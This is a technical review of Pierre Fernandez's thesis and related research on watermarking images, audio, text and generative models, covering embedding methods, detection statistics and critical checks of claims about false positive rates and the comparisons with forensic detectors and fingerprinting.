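# Pierre Fernandez on watermarking images, audio, video, text and AI models

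## What is a digital watermark, and why does Fernandez prefer it to other ways of tracing content?

A digital watermark is a hidden signal in a picture, recording, text or AI model that a matching program can detect later. Viewers and listeners should not notice it. The word comes from papermaking. In thirteenth-century Italy, papermakers used wire to thin parts of a sheet, leaving a mark that showed against the light. Digital watermarks arrived in the early 1990s, as the internet made copying easy. Hollywood studios use them to trace whose copy of a film leaked. Research slowed in the 2010s but picked up again with generative AI, because companies and governments now want to know which images, voices and texts are AI-generated.

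Pierre Fernandez, a research scientist at Meta, began the company's watermarking research as a doctoral student in 2021. The result was Fernandez's thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a joint project of the Rennes centre of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. Fernandez defended it in January 2025. It treats three uses of watermarks:

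- **Content moderation.** A platform marks images as they enter, so that it can recognise later copies of material it has already flagged.
- **Tracing AI-generated content.** A company marks whatever its image, speech or text generator produces.
- **Monitoring models.** A developer checks whether someone has trained a new model on its model's output, or has leaked a copy of the model itself.

The thesis has no chapter on video. Fernandez's team at Meta covered video in later work on systems called VideoSeal and Pixel Seal.

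Two shorter works accompany the thesis. In *A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content*, Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2025) classify methods by where each adds the mark in a model's deployment, and conclude that no single method is best for everyone. Fernandez returned to the choice from a production perspective in a June conference talk, *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance* (2026).

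### A message through a noisy channel

Fernandez describes watermarking as a communication system. An embedder takes the original file and a message, usually a string of bits, and produces a copy that differs very slightly from the original. Many image systems do this by computing a faint pattern δ and adding it to the picture:

x_w = x_o + α · δ

Here x_o is the original, x_w is the watermarked copy, and α sets the strength of the mark. People may then crop, compress, brighten or repost the copy, which adds noise to the channel. An extractor estimates the message from the altered copy. In an example from Fernandez's talk, the extractor gets 95 of 100 bits right on a marked image and 51 on an ordinary photograph, about what random guessing would give. The detector flags a file when the number of matching bits passes a chosen threshold.

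A multi-bit watermark carries a message that someone can read out, such as the identity of an owner or user, while a zero-bit watermark can only be detected as present or absent. Any multi-bit system can serve as a zero-bit one if the embedder writes the same message every time and the detector counts how many bits match it.

Designers judge a watermark by three criteria. Imperceptibility means that people cannot see or hear it, payload is the number of bits it carries, and robustness is its ability to survive ordinary processing. Improving one tends to worsen another. A larger α makes the mark easier to recover after compression, but also easier to see. In one of Fernandez's experiments, raising the payload to 64 bits drastically increased the error rate. Security, the mark's resistance to people who try to remove, read or forge it, is often a fourth criterion. It differs from robustness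 because an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, whereas ordinary processing, such as a phone compressing a photograph, is not aimed at the watermark.

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The false positive rate is the probability that it flags an unmarked file, and the true positive rate is the probability that it flags a marked one. A looser threshold raises both. The false positive rate matters a great deal for a large platform. Fernandez points out that with billions of uploads a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of false alarms.

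### The three rivals

Forensic detectors, also called passive detectors, look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, such as odd frequencies in an image or unusual word probabilities in a text. Their great advantage is that nobody has to mark anything beforehand, but Fernandez objects that they are brittle. One leading detector fell to chance level when researchers compressed the generated images as JPEGs. All the genuine images in its training data were JPEGs, so it had learned to recognise the file format. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports the same fault in one of its own test collections. Fernandez also expects forensic detectors to get worse as generators improve and leave fewer traces. Even a correct verdict of "AI-generated" may not show where an image came from, as Google's researchers stress in *SynthID-Image* (2025), their account of the watermark on all of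 Google's AI imagery.

In fingerprinting, a program turns each known file into a list of numbers, the fingerprint, which should change little when someone edits the file. Engineers used to design this calculation by hand, but newer systems usually use a neural network. A platform stores the fingerprints in a database and compares every new upload with them. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, finds child abuse images this way. To trace AI output, though, a company would have to keep the fingerprint of everything its generators made, and Fernandez objects that this scales badly. Outsiders also cannot check a file without access to the database.

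The third alternative is signed metadata. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The camera or generator attaches a record of where the file came from and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can verify the signature with the public key, and it is extremely hard to forge. But the record is easily lost, because re-uploads and screenshots often don't preserve it. Fernandez cites a 2018 study by the company Imatag, in which only 3% of images on the internet had copyright metadata. That figure predates C2PA and concerns a different kind of record, so it is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measure of it today.

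A watermark is part of the pixels or samples, so it can survive a screenshot. It needs no archive of past outputs, and its designer can calculate the false positive rate in advance. *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, by Fernandez, Level and Furon, calls watermarking's advantages over forensics and fingerprinting "undeniable" and its adoption inevitable. In the conclusion of his thesis, Fernandez gives two figures for this superiority, and both need scrutiny.

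### The comparison with fingerprints

Fernandez writes that watermarking achieves about 8 times better recall than fingerprinting after crops that keep half the image. Recall here is the share of edited images whose original the system correctly identifies. The figure comes from an experiment first reported in *Active Image Indexing* (2022), the paper behind the thesis's fifth chapter. Fingerprint search had to find the original of each edited image in a database of one million, while two watermarking systems, HiDDeN and Fernandez's own SSL Watermarking, had to read back a 20-bit serial number, which is enough to number about a million images.

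The experiment also included a hybrid of Fernandez's own, active indexing, which alters an image slightly before release so that search will find it more easily. A search index saves time by dividing the space of fingerprints into cells and looking only in the cell where the query lands. It also saves memory by storing a rounded version of each fingerprint. If an edit pushes a picture's fingerprint across a cell border, the search misses it. Active indexing adjusts the pixels in ten small steps to minimise

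‖f(I) − q(f(I_o))‖² + λ‖I − I_o‖²

where f computes the fingerprint, q(f(I_o)) is the rounded fingerprint of the original image I_o, and I is the altered image. The first term pulls the fingerprint away from the border. The second, weighted by λ, keeps the picture close to the original. No message goes in, so active indexing is not a watermark, although it too changes the content before publication.

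| Edit | Ordinary search | Active indexing | SSL Watermarking | HiDDeN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Crop to half | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| JPEG compression | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Resizing | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Hue shift | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Blur | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Meme layout | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Average, all edits tested | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

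On crops, HiDDeN scored 0.92 against 0.14, which is about 6.6 times as high, not 8 times. The other watermark did slightly worse on crops than ordinary search. Ordinary search beat both watermarks on JPEG compression and resizing. Active indexing matched or beat them on everything except crops and memes.

Fernandez also deliberately chose a weak baseline, an index that degrades the fingerprints badly, to make the effect of active indexing visible. It searches one of 4,096 cells and keeps 8 bytes per image. With a finer index, which keeps 32 bytes and takes 1.9 milliseconds per search instead of 0.38, ordinary search finds 88% of the half-crops. Exhaustive search finds all of them but takes 252 milliseconds. Compared with these results, HiDDeN's advantage on crops nearly or entirely disappears.

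The test also put the watermarks at a disadvantage. A single wrong bit out of 20 counted as a failure, with no error correction. If each bit independently has a 90% chance of being right, all 20 are right only 12% of the time, though 18 correct bits out of 20 would be good evidence that a mark is present. Fernandez also ran SSL Watermarking without the simulated edits that would have made it more robust. A platform with billions of images would need a cruder search than the exhaustive one, but it would also need serial numbers of 30 bits or more, and longer messages are harder to hide. So the experiment gives no general ratio between the two technologies. If anything, it favors active indexing, though the alteration that method makes suits only the network and index it was computed for.

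### The comparison with forensic detectors

Fernandez also writes that on cropped, resized and compressed images, watermarking reaches the same true positive rate as forensics at a false positive rate 10 million times smaller. The comparison uses Stable Signature, a method by Fernandez and colleagues that fine-tunes part of an image generator so that every picture it makes carries a 48-bit mark. They generated 1,000 images for each of ten random signatures. At a false positive rate of one in a billion, the detector caught 99% of the unedited images, 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and JPEG compression. The forensic baseline, a detector that Corvi and colleagues published in 2022, caught about half of generated images at a false positive rate of around one in a hundred, which is 10 million times higher.

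Fernandez measured the watermark's true positive rate but calculated its false positive rate from a formula, because an ordinary test set is too small to measure a rate of one error in a billion. This is legitimate if the formula's assumptions hold. Still, the factor of 10 million compares a calculated rate with an observed one, and it applies to one detector from 2022.

An independent test supports the direction of the claim. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Image Detection*, tested five passive detectors and four watermarks, including Stable Signature, on genuine and generated images. On unedited images, three of the watermarks scored 100% accuracy and Stable Signature 99%. The best of the three passive detectors the team trained averaged 96.5%, even on the kinds of image it had trained on. The passive detectors' average accuracy fell by 29% on kinds of image they had not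 trained on. The watermarks also did better after ordinary edits and under deliberate attack. With 1,000 genuine test images per collection, however, the experiment was too small to confirm anything like a factor of 10 million.

Passive detectors and image generators have both advanced since 2022. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) gives accuracies from November 2026. The detector B-Free, as released, scores 98.9% on Stable Diffusion 2, an older generator, but 92.9% on the recent Nano Banana Pro and 72.1% on GPT-Image-2. Fernandez's prediction that detection would get harder holds up fairly well, though not uniformly, because B-Free does worse on GPT-Image-1.5 (60.2%) than on the newer GPT-Image-2. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also reports that existing detectors lose accuracy on images from GPT Image2 and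 Nano Banana2.

Detectors have even more trouble with images from actual news events. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) collects 600 generated or edited images that circulated as evidence for claims about public events, along with 638 genuine photographs. All ten visual detectors did worse on it than their averages on older benchmarks, and 37% of the fakes were labelled real by at least three quarters of the detectors tested. Even a detector with 99% accuracy would make about ten million mistakes a day on a platform with a billion daily uploads. Fernandez's preference for watermarks is therefore sound for images that carry one.

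Many images carry no watermark. *Fusion Under Component Failure* points out that provenance signals cover only generators whose makers cooperate, so passive detection is the only option for the rest. Fernandez concedes that criminal groups and hostile states will train generators without watermarks, but he holds that forensic methods are "doomed to fail" there as well because they lack examples to train on. That goes too far, since a retrained version of B-Free in the November 2026 comparison scored 95.2% on Nano Banana Pro and 76.4% on GPT-Image-2 with no images from either in its new training data. Such a detector is far too unreliable to label a billion uploads automatically, but it could help a journalist who has one suspicious picture and other evidence to weigh.

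### Marking what is genuine

Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, argues that researchers should authenticate genuine images and recordings instead of trying to mark AI-generated ones. Every real photograph or recording begins at a physical sensor, so the camera or microphone could sign it cryptographically at the moment of capture. Kherraz compares this to the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine sites. Kherraz thinks AI watermarks are still worth working on for text, because text doesn't come from a sensor.

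Fernandez accepts part of this. The thesis recommends signed metadata for genuine content, because a photographer who wants credit has reason to keep the signature, whereas someone passing off an AI image as real has reason to remove it. The disagreement is over what to conclude when a file has no signature. Until nearly every device signs its files and nearly every platform preserves the signatures, an unsigned picture may be a fake or a real photograph that someone forwarded as a screenshot. A watermark in the pixels could help with the screenshot, and by 2026 Fernandez was also considering this approach. In the talk, Fernandez proposes a small embedder on cameras and phones to mark real content and a separate one on servers to mark AI output, and asks whether a single extractor could read both.

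## Should the mark be added after the content is made or while it is made?

The taxonomy by Fernandez and colleagues has three categories:

- **Post-hoc watermarking** uses a separate program to add the mark to a finished image, recording or text.
- **Out-of-model watermarking** changes how the generator runs, for example how it picks each word, but leaves its weights alone. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.
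- **In-model watermarking** changes the weights, so that everything the model produces carries the mark.

Out-of-model and in-model methods both add the watermark during generation. Fernandez explains in the thesis that someone with a copy of the generator can run it without an out-of-model mark, whereas an in-model method builds the watermarking into the weights.

### Marking finished content

Many post-hoc image systems follow HiDDeN, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2018. It trains two neural networks together, an embedder and an extractor. Each round of training has five steps:

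1. The embedder hides a message m of k bits in an image x_o by adding a faint pattern, which gives the marked image x_w.
2. The program applies a random edit T to the marked image, such as a crop, a rotation or JPEG compression.
3. The extractor takes the edited image and outputs one number m′ for each bit. A positive number means 1 and a negative number means 0.
4. The program calculates two losses, or measures of error. The perceptual loss measures how visibly x_w differs from x_o, and the message loss measures how far the extractor's output is from m.
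5. The program adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the two losses.

A common choice for the message loss is

−(1/k) Σ [m_i log σ(m′_i) + (1 − m_i) log(1 − σ(m′_i))]

where σ converts each output into a number between 0 and 1, the extractor's estimated probability that the bit is 1. The loss is small when the extractor is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. A stronger pattern reduces the message loss but increases the perceptual loss, so training settles on a compromise.

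JPEG compression complicates the last step. To adjust the embedder, the program has to calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the losses, but JPEG rounds values off, so a tiny change usually has no effect at all. The usual solution is to treat the damage from compression as a fixed amount added to the image:

x_t = x_w + nograd(T(x_w) − x_w)

Here x_t is the edited image, and "nograd" means that the program ignores the bracket when it calculates the adjustments. The extractor receives a compressed picture, but the program adjusts the embedder as if the picture had not been compressed.

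The simulated edits matter a great deal. In a small test with 16-bit messages, Fernandez compared an extractor trained with them to one trained without them. After JPEG compression, the extractor trained without them read 50% of the bits correctly, which is no better than guessing, while the other read 90%. After a 90-degree rotation, the figures were 56% and 99%. Both extractors handled crops well.

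Later systems refine this design. *Pixel Seal*, by Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (December 2025), drops the perceptual loss. It trains a third network, the discriminator, to tell marked images from originals, and trains the embedder to make marked images that the discriminator mistakes for originals. Pixel Seal shrinks every picture to 256 × 256 pixels, computes the pattern, and enlarges the pattern to fit the original picture, so one network can handle any size of image. An example in Fernandez's talk hides 256 bits at a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 48 decibels. PSNR measures how close two images are, and 48 decibels corresponds to a typical change of one step on the usual 0–255 scale of pixel brightness. Meta's Video Seal uses the embedder-extractor design for video, and Souček and colleagues adapted Pixel Seal to video by pooling the watermark across frames.

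AudioSeal, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues published in 2024, does the same for speech. Its main innovation is to locate the mark within a recording. Changing a single word can reverse a recording's meaning, and a detector that produces one result for the whole file may miss such a small edit. AudioSeal's detector gives a separate probability for every 1/16,000 of a second. To teach it where the mark starts and stops, the team took one-second marked clips and chose five short stretches of each. They restored the original, unmarked sound in 40% of cases, substituted silence in 20% and another recording in 20%, and left the remaining 20% unchanged.

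People tend not to hear a quiet sound that occurs at the same time and pitch as a louder one. AudioSeal's training therefore penalises the watermark for being loud relative to the speech around it, so the mark follows the shape of the voice. Listeners in a test rated speech marked by AudioSeal 77 out of 100 on average, against 80 for unmarked speech and 72 for WavMark, an earlier system. The margins of error for the two watermarks overlap, so the test doesn't establish that AudioSeal sounds better.

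AudioSeal's clearer advantage over WavMark is speed, with detection up to a hundred times faster. WavMark's detector tries to decode a message, moves forward a twentieth of a second, and tries again until it finds a fixed 10-bit pattern. Unmarked audio, which is most of what a platform checks, doesn't contain the pattern, so the detector has to search the whole recording this way. AudioSeal's detector runs over the recording only once. Its watermark can also carry a 16-bit message to identify the version of the model that produced the speech.

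### Marking text as the model picks each word

Words can't be changed by invisibly small amounts the way pixels can. Older text watermarks swapped synonyms or rearranged sentences, and some carried only one or two bits per sentence. Language models offer a better opportunity because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is chosen at random. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then draws the next token according to those probabilities.

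Soon after the release of ChatGPT, two groups found ways to steer a language model's random choice of each token with a secret key. In both methods, a formula turns the key and the last few tokens into a number that seeds a random number generator. Someone with the key can later recreate the same random numbers from the text, without running the model.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the random numbers to put part of the vocabulary on a green list, and add a fixed bonus to the logit of every green token. Suppose a text begins "The weather was", and the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.5, "wet" 0.3 and "mild" 0.2. Only "wet" is green, and the bonus is 2. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the word's weight by e², or about 7.39, so the weight of "wet" rises from 0.3 to 2.22. The three weights add up to 2.92, so the probability of "wet" becomes 2.22/2.92, or 76%. "Cold" falls to 17% and "mild"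 to 7%.

Other seeds would favour other words, but averaging over seeds does not restore the original probabilities. If each of the three words is equally likely to be the green one, their average probabilities are 42%, 32% and 26%, instead of 50%, 30% and 20%. The watermark makes unlikely words more common. A larger bonus makes the mark easier to detect but makes the writing worse.

Aaronson and Kirchner's rule avoids this distortion. The generator gives each word a random number r between 0 and 1, and the program picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability:

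| Word | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| wet | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| mild | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

"Wet" is chosen because it has the highest score. The exponent lowers the scores of unlikely words more, so "mild" would have needed an r above 0.86 to beat it. Averaged over all possible keys, each word is chosen with exactly the probability p that the model gave it. This is because the word with the largest r^(1/p) also has the smallest −ln(r)/p. When r is uniformly random, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of p per minute. The chance that a particular event comes first is its rate divided by the total of all the rates. Here the rates are probabilities that add up to 1, so that chance is p.

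This guarantee holds on average over keys. A company normally keeps one key, so the same preceding tokens always produce the same random numbers. If the formula uses only the previous one or two tokens, the same combinations keep coming up, and the text favours certain words after them. Using more tokens reduces the repetition but makes the mark more fragile, because changing a word then spoils the random numbers for more of the words after it.

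Both methods also need more than one likely next word. If one word is almost certain to come next, a secret key can do little to change the outcome. Code is harder to mark than ordinary prose because a program often allows only one correct continuation.

The same techniques can mark existing text. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), Fernandez, Sander and colleagues had a language model rewrite documents while applying a watermark to its word choices. A publisher could do this to a book before release and later check whether an AI company had trained on it. The method works well on open-ended prose but poorly on code. The Aaronson-Kirchner rule, although one of the oldest, did best under ordinary random sampling. However, rephrasing changes the author's words, which would be unacceptable for a contract or a poem.

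### Marking what an image depicts

Out-of-model methods also exist for images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Tree-Ring, a 2023 method by Wen and colleagues, adds a ring-shaped pattern to the starting noise. To detect the mark, a program runs the diffusion process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings.

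Changing the starting noise changes the content of the picture, such as the position or shape of objects. Fernandez calls this semantic watermarking. A post-hoc embedder can make only small changes because its output has to stay very close to an existing image. A generator has no original to match, so it can make much larger changes without anyone noticing, which makes the mark harder to remove.

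Some image generators, like language models, produce a sequence of tokens. Each token stands for a visual element, and a decoder turns the sequence into a picture. A company can mark these images with a green list, as it would mark text. The detector converts the picture back into tokens and counts the green ones. Jovanović, Fernandez and colleagues used this approach in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025). In Fernandez's talk, a marked picture of a black hen has a p-value of about one in eight million, which is the probability that an unmarked image would score at least that high by chance. The conversion doesn't recover every token correctly, and each error weakens the evidence. Even so, Fernandez reports that such marks survive neural compression and some deliberate removal attempts that often defeat the best post-hoc systems.

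### Building the mark into the weights

Stable Signature, the 2023 method that Fernandez compared with forensic detectors, is an in-model watermark. It works on latent diffusion models, which first generate a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. Fernandez changed only the decoder. The team first trained an embedder and extractor in the manner of HiDDeN, which took about a day on eight graphics processors (GPUs). They then threw the embedder away and adjusted the decoder until the extractor read a chosen 48-bit message in its images. The adjustment minimised

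L = L_m + λ·L_i

where L_m is the message loss and L_i measures the visible difference between the pictures that the adjusted and original decoders make from the same latent. With λ set to 0.2, this took 100 steps, fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one GPU. Each new message needs only another minute of adjustment, because the extractor stays the same.

Fernandez compared Stable Signature with four post-hoc methods. DCT-DWT, an older technique, hides the message in an image's frequencies. SSL Watermarking and FNNS adjust the pixels of each image until a fixed network reads the message. The scores below are bit accuracies, so guessing would score 0.50. The combined edit crops the image to half, brightens it and compresses it as a JPEG.

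| Method | Added seconds per image | No edit | Crop to a tenth | Brighten | Combined edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature (in-model) | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| HiDDeN (post-hoc) | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| FNNS (post-hoc) | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| SSL Watermarking (post-hoc) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| DCT-DWT (post-hoc) | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

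HiDDeN was at least as robust as Stable Signature in every test. The comparison somewhat overstates HiDDeN's performance, because its errors on unmarked images do not follow the simple statistics that Fernandez uses to calculate false positive rates. Its images also tended to have more visible flaws. Still, nothing in the table suggests that in-model marks survive ordinary editing better than marks added afterward.

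Stable Signature's main advantages were that it added no time per image and could protect a model whose weights were public. The public code for Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, added a DCT-DWT mark after generation, and anyone could turn it off by disabling one line of code. Removing Stable Signature requires altering the decoder, which takes more skill, though later researchers managed it.

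*Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi et al., 2026) presents DistSeal, a method for both closed and open models. For a closed model, an embedder adds the mark to the latent before the decoder turns it into pixels. This is faster than marking the full-size picture, and the company can change the message from image to image. For an open release, the team alters the generator or the decoder so that it embeds the same message in every image. DistSeal also shows that the line between post-hoc and generation-time methods is blurry. The paper calls the embedder "post-hoc" even though it acts before the picture exists, and Fernandez's talk lists DistSeal among generation-time methods.

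In-model marks for text are less common. One approach trains a new model on the output of a watermarked one, so that it learns to favour the same words. Another adds a little random noise to some of the weights and uses that noise as the secret key. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, considers Fernandez's taxonomy incomplete for text and distinguishes four steps at which a mark can enter: training the model, editing its weights, calculating the probabilities of the next token, and picking the token. The first two are in-model in Fernandez's terms, and the last two are out-of-model. This more detailed scheme usefully separates a green list, which changes the probabilities, from a method that changes only the pick. The separation is not perfectly clean, since Souverain discusses the Aaronson-Kirchner rule under both headings.

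Souverain describes in-model marking as the most promising way to meet European rules on AI-generated text, partly because the marks are hard to remove and do little harm to the writing. But they can weaken when someone trains the model further or merges it with another. Fernandez's recent advice to companies is different.

### Why companies usually add the mark afterwards

In the thesis, Fernandez calls generation-time marking "more robust and secure" than post-hoc marking, a phrase that also appears in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024), which Fernandez co-wrote. As of June 2026, Fernandez still considered generation-time marks more secure against deliberate removal, but described post-hoc marks as far more flexible and said that companies use them almost all the time, except for text. Google's SynthID-Image, Adobe's TrustMark and Meta's Pixel Seal all use a separate embedder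 and extractor.

This was only a partial reversal, because the thesis already warns that Stable Signature is intrusive. A company has to modify every generator it runs and check the quality of its images again. The thesis recommends post-hoc marking where a company doesn't plan to release the weights or wants to use the same mark for many purposes. In the talk, Fernandez describes the drawbacks more concretely. He imagines that Meta's watermarking team has persuaded its colleagues to use Tree-Ring in an image generator.

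The first problem is that detection is slow, because running the diffusion process backwards takes about ten seconds per image. At that speed, a platform with a billion uploads a day would need roughly 116,000 processors running continuously, if each handled one image at a time. Offering detection to outsiders would also be expensive. When Meta replaces the generator, the work doubles, because the detector has to run every upload backwards through both the old model and the new one.

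Marking content while it is made also raises organisational problems. The people who build image generators do not like other teams interfering with their models, and every built-in watermark complicates the next update. Meta also sells devices that take photographs, which involve no generator, so the company would have to develop a post-hoc mark anyway.

The objections about detection apply to Tree-Ring much more than to generation-time marking in general. Stable Signature's extractor reads an image in a single pass and keeps working if Meta replaces the diffusion model but keeps the decoder. A new decoder would need only a short adjustment to carry the same message. The resistance of other teams and the need to mark photographs are therefore stronger arguments against in-model marks, at least for a company that keeps its weights private. Neither argument is a reason for a developer who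 publishes an image model to choose post-hoc marking, since users can skip that step.

Fernandez speaks from experience at one large company. According to Fernandez's CV, Meta has used the team's research and models in its image generator Imagine, its video generator Movie Gen, Facebook videos and the Instagram feed, where automated copy detection saves $1.4 million a year. A single post-hoc system is especially attractive to a company with so many products. A small firm with one image generator and fewer files to check might reasonably choose differently.

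Text is the exception because marking it during generation takes less work than marking it afterwards. Post-hoc marking would require a second model to rewrite every answer, whereas a green list or the Aaronson-Kirchner rule changes only a quick step the program already performs. Detection takes little computation, since it needs the key and the text but not the model, and a new version of the model can keep the old key. InfoQ (2026) describes green-list marking as the core of the industry's response to European labelling rules for text. The teams that build language models still have to accept a change to how their models pick words.

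## How can a detector prove that a file or a model carries the mark?

Whatever the watermarking method, the detector computes a score, such as the number of bits that match a signature or the number of green tokens in a text. An unmarked file can score high by chance, so the detector runs a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the file carries no mark. It flags the file if the p-value, the chance that an unmarked file would score at least that high, is below a limit set in advance. This limit is the false positive rate.

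Platforms need a very low false positive rate. Fernandez calculates that on a platform receiving a billion images a day, Corvi and colleagues' forensic detector would wrongly flag 10 million images a day while catching half of the generated ones, because its false positive rate is one in 100. A rate of one in a million would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day.

The probability that a flagged file is unmarked depends on how rare the mark is, so a p-value alone does not give it. Suppose only 1,000 of those billion images carry the mark, and the detector finds them all. At a false positive rate of one in a million, it would also flag about 1,000 unmarked images, so about half of its flags would be wrong. The limit on the false positive rate has to be stricter when fewer images carry the mark.

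### Counting matching bits

Stable Signature, the in-model image watermark that Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues presented in *The Stable Signature* (2023), carries 48 bits. If the extractor's output on an unmarked image is like 48 coin tosses, about 24 bits will match the company's signature. The chance that at least τ of them match is

P(M ≥ τ) = [C(48, τ) + C(48, τ+1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2^48

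where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 48. For τ = 41 this comes to about 3 in 10 million, and for τ = 40 to 1.7 in a million. A company that will accept at most one false alarm per million images therefore sets the threshold at 41. A marked image can lose up to seven bits and still pass. At a false positive rate below one in a million, Fernandez and colleagues detected generated images with over 90% accuracy even after cropping them to a tenth of their area.

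A company can also give each customer a copy of the generator with a different signature, and trace an image to the customer whose signature matches best. Every extra signature is another chance of a false match. If one comparison has a false positive rate of f, then N comparisons have a rate of

1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N·f

With 1,000 users, f must be below one in a billion, which raises the threshold from 41 to 44. With 100,000 users, the threshold is 46, so at most two bits can be wrong.

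Fernandez tested this by making 1,000 versions of the decoder and generating 100 images with each. With 100,000 users, the detector would identify the right one for 98% of unedited images, but for only 40% after a combination of cropping, brightening and JPEG compression. Fernandez extrapolated these figures from the 1,000 models by adding random signatures that belonged to no model, which assumes that further models would mark their images as reliably as the first 1,000 did.

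The detector never identified the wrong user. When it failed, it usually identified no one, because a threshold strict enough to exclude unmarked images also makes it hard to confuse two signatures. Fernandez argues that even a 40% chance of identifying the user from one image is a deterrent, since the detector would identify someone who makes three images about 80% of the time. That figure assumes each image is an independent chance. Plain, uniform pictures carry the mark poorly, so someone who makes only those would be less likely to be identified.

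### When the bits are not fair coins

The formula works only if the extractor's bits on unmarked images are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At first, one bit came out as 1 on about 95% of unmarked images, and some bits tended to vary together. A signature that happened to share these tendencies would match unmarked images far too often.

Fernandez corrected this with a step called whitening. The program runs the extractor on a set of unmarked photographs and records the average output μ and the covariance, which describes how the outputs vary together. An extra layer then turns each output y into

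Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (y − μ)

Subtracting μ removes the bias. U and Λ come from the covariance. Uᵀ rotates the outputs into uncorrelated directions, and Λ^(−1/2) gives each direction the same spread. Whitening made the bits behave more like fair coins, but the most biased bit still came out the same way 68% of the time, compared with 52% in a simulation of fair coins.

Fernandez then compared 1.4 million unmarked images with ten random signatures. The average false positive rate matched the formula closely down to about one in a million, and below that it was slightly lower than predicted. This supports the formula, but averaging over signatures makes the test easier to pass, because a randomly chosen signature matches any fixed string of bits exactly as coin tosses would, however biased the extractor is. A company should test the one signature it uses, since that signature's rate could be higher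 or lower than the average. Also, 14 million comparisons are too few to confirm the rate of one in a billion that Fernandez used against the forensic detector.

The problem is worse for some audio watermarks. On 10,000 genuine recordings, the bits from WavMark's extractor leaned towards 0, with an average score of 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the hidden message is all zeros, the real false positive rate is therefore much higher than the calculated one. AudioSeal doesn't count bits for detection, but it has no formula for its false positive rate. Fernandez therefore recommends it as a filter for suspicious recordings, not as definitive proof.

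### Exact tests for text

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), which Fernandez wrote with four colleagues, found similar trouble in text detection. The usual method was the Z-test:

Z = (S − Tμ₀) / (σ₀√T)

Here S is the total score of a text with T tokens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of one token's score in unmarked text. The test treats Z as following a normal distribution, or bell curve. This approximation is good for typical scores in a long text but poor for the extreme scores that matter at very low error rates.

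An exact test is available for the Aaronson-Kirchner rule. The detector recreates the random number r for each token and adds up −ln(1 − r), so marked text, which favours a high r, gets a high total. In unmarked text r is uniformly random, each term follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the total of T terms follows a gamma distribution. The p-value of a score s is then

p = Γ(T, s) / Γ(T)

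where Γ(T, s) is the integral of x^(T−1)·e^(−x) from s to infinity, and Γ(T) is the same integral from zero. An unmarked text of 100 tokens scores about 100. For a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the exact cut-off is about 149. The Z-test would put it at about 143, where the true rate is between six and seven in 100,000.

For a green list, the exact test is again binomial. The chance of a match is now the green share of the vocabulary, which was a quarter in these experiments.

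Repetition causes a second error because a recurring phrase is scored against the same green lists each time, so the detector counts one coincidence repeatedly. Fernandez shows an unmarked article that lists species of the insect genus *Nesothrips*. Its 256 tokens repeat the name so often that its p-value is 10^−21, normally overwhelming evidence of a watermark. The detector can avoid this error by scoring each combination of preceding tokens and current token only once.

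Earlier studies had checked false positives on only about 500 unmarked texts. Fernandez tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages in many languages with ten keys, which gave a million tests for each setting. The Z-test produced far more false positives than it should have. The exact tests brought the rate closer to the expected one, and counting repetitions only once removed almost all of the remaining difference. The rate stayed slightly too high only for a mark that ignores the preceding tokens.

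Reliable p-values let Fernandez measure how many marked texts the detector catches at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. The table compares untouched texts with texts in which each token had a 30% chance of being replaced by a program. The green-list bonus was 3.

| Preceding tokens used | Aaronson-Kirchner, untouched | Aaronson-Kirchner, 30% replaced | Green list, untouched | Green list, 30% replaced |
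|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 9% | 58% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 20% | 77% | 30% |
| 4 | 71% | 6% | 76% | 3% |

Even on unedited text, the detector missed about a quarter of the answers at best. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text, especially if someone has edited it.

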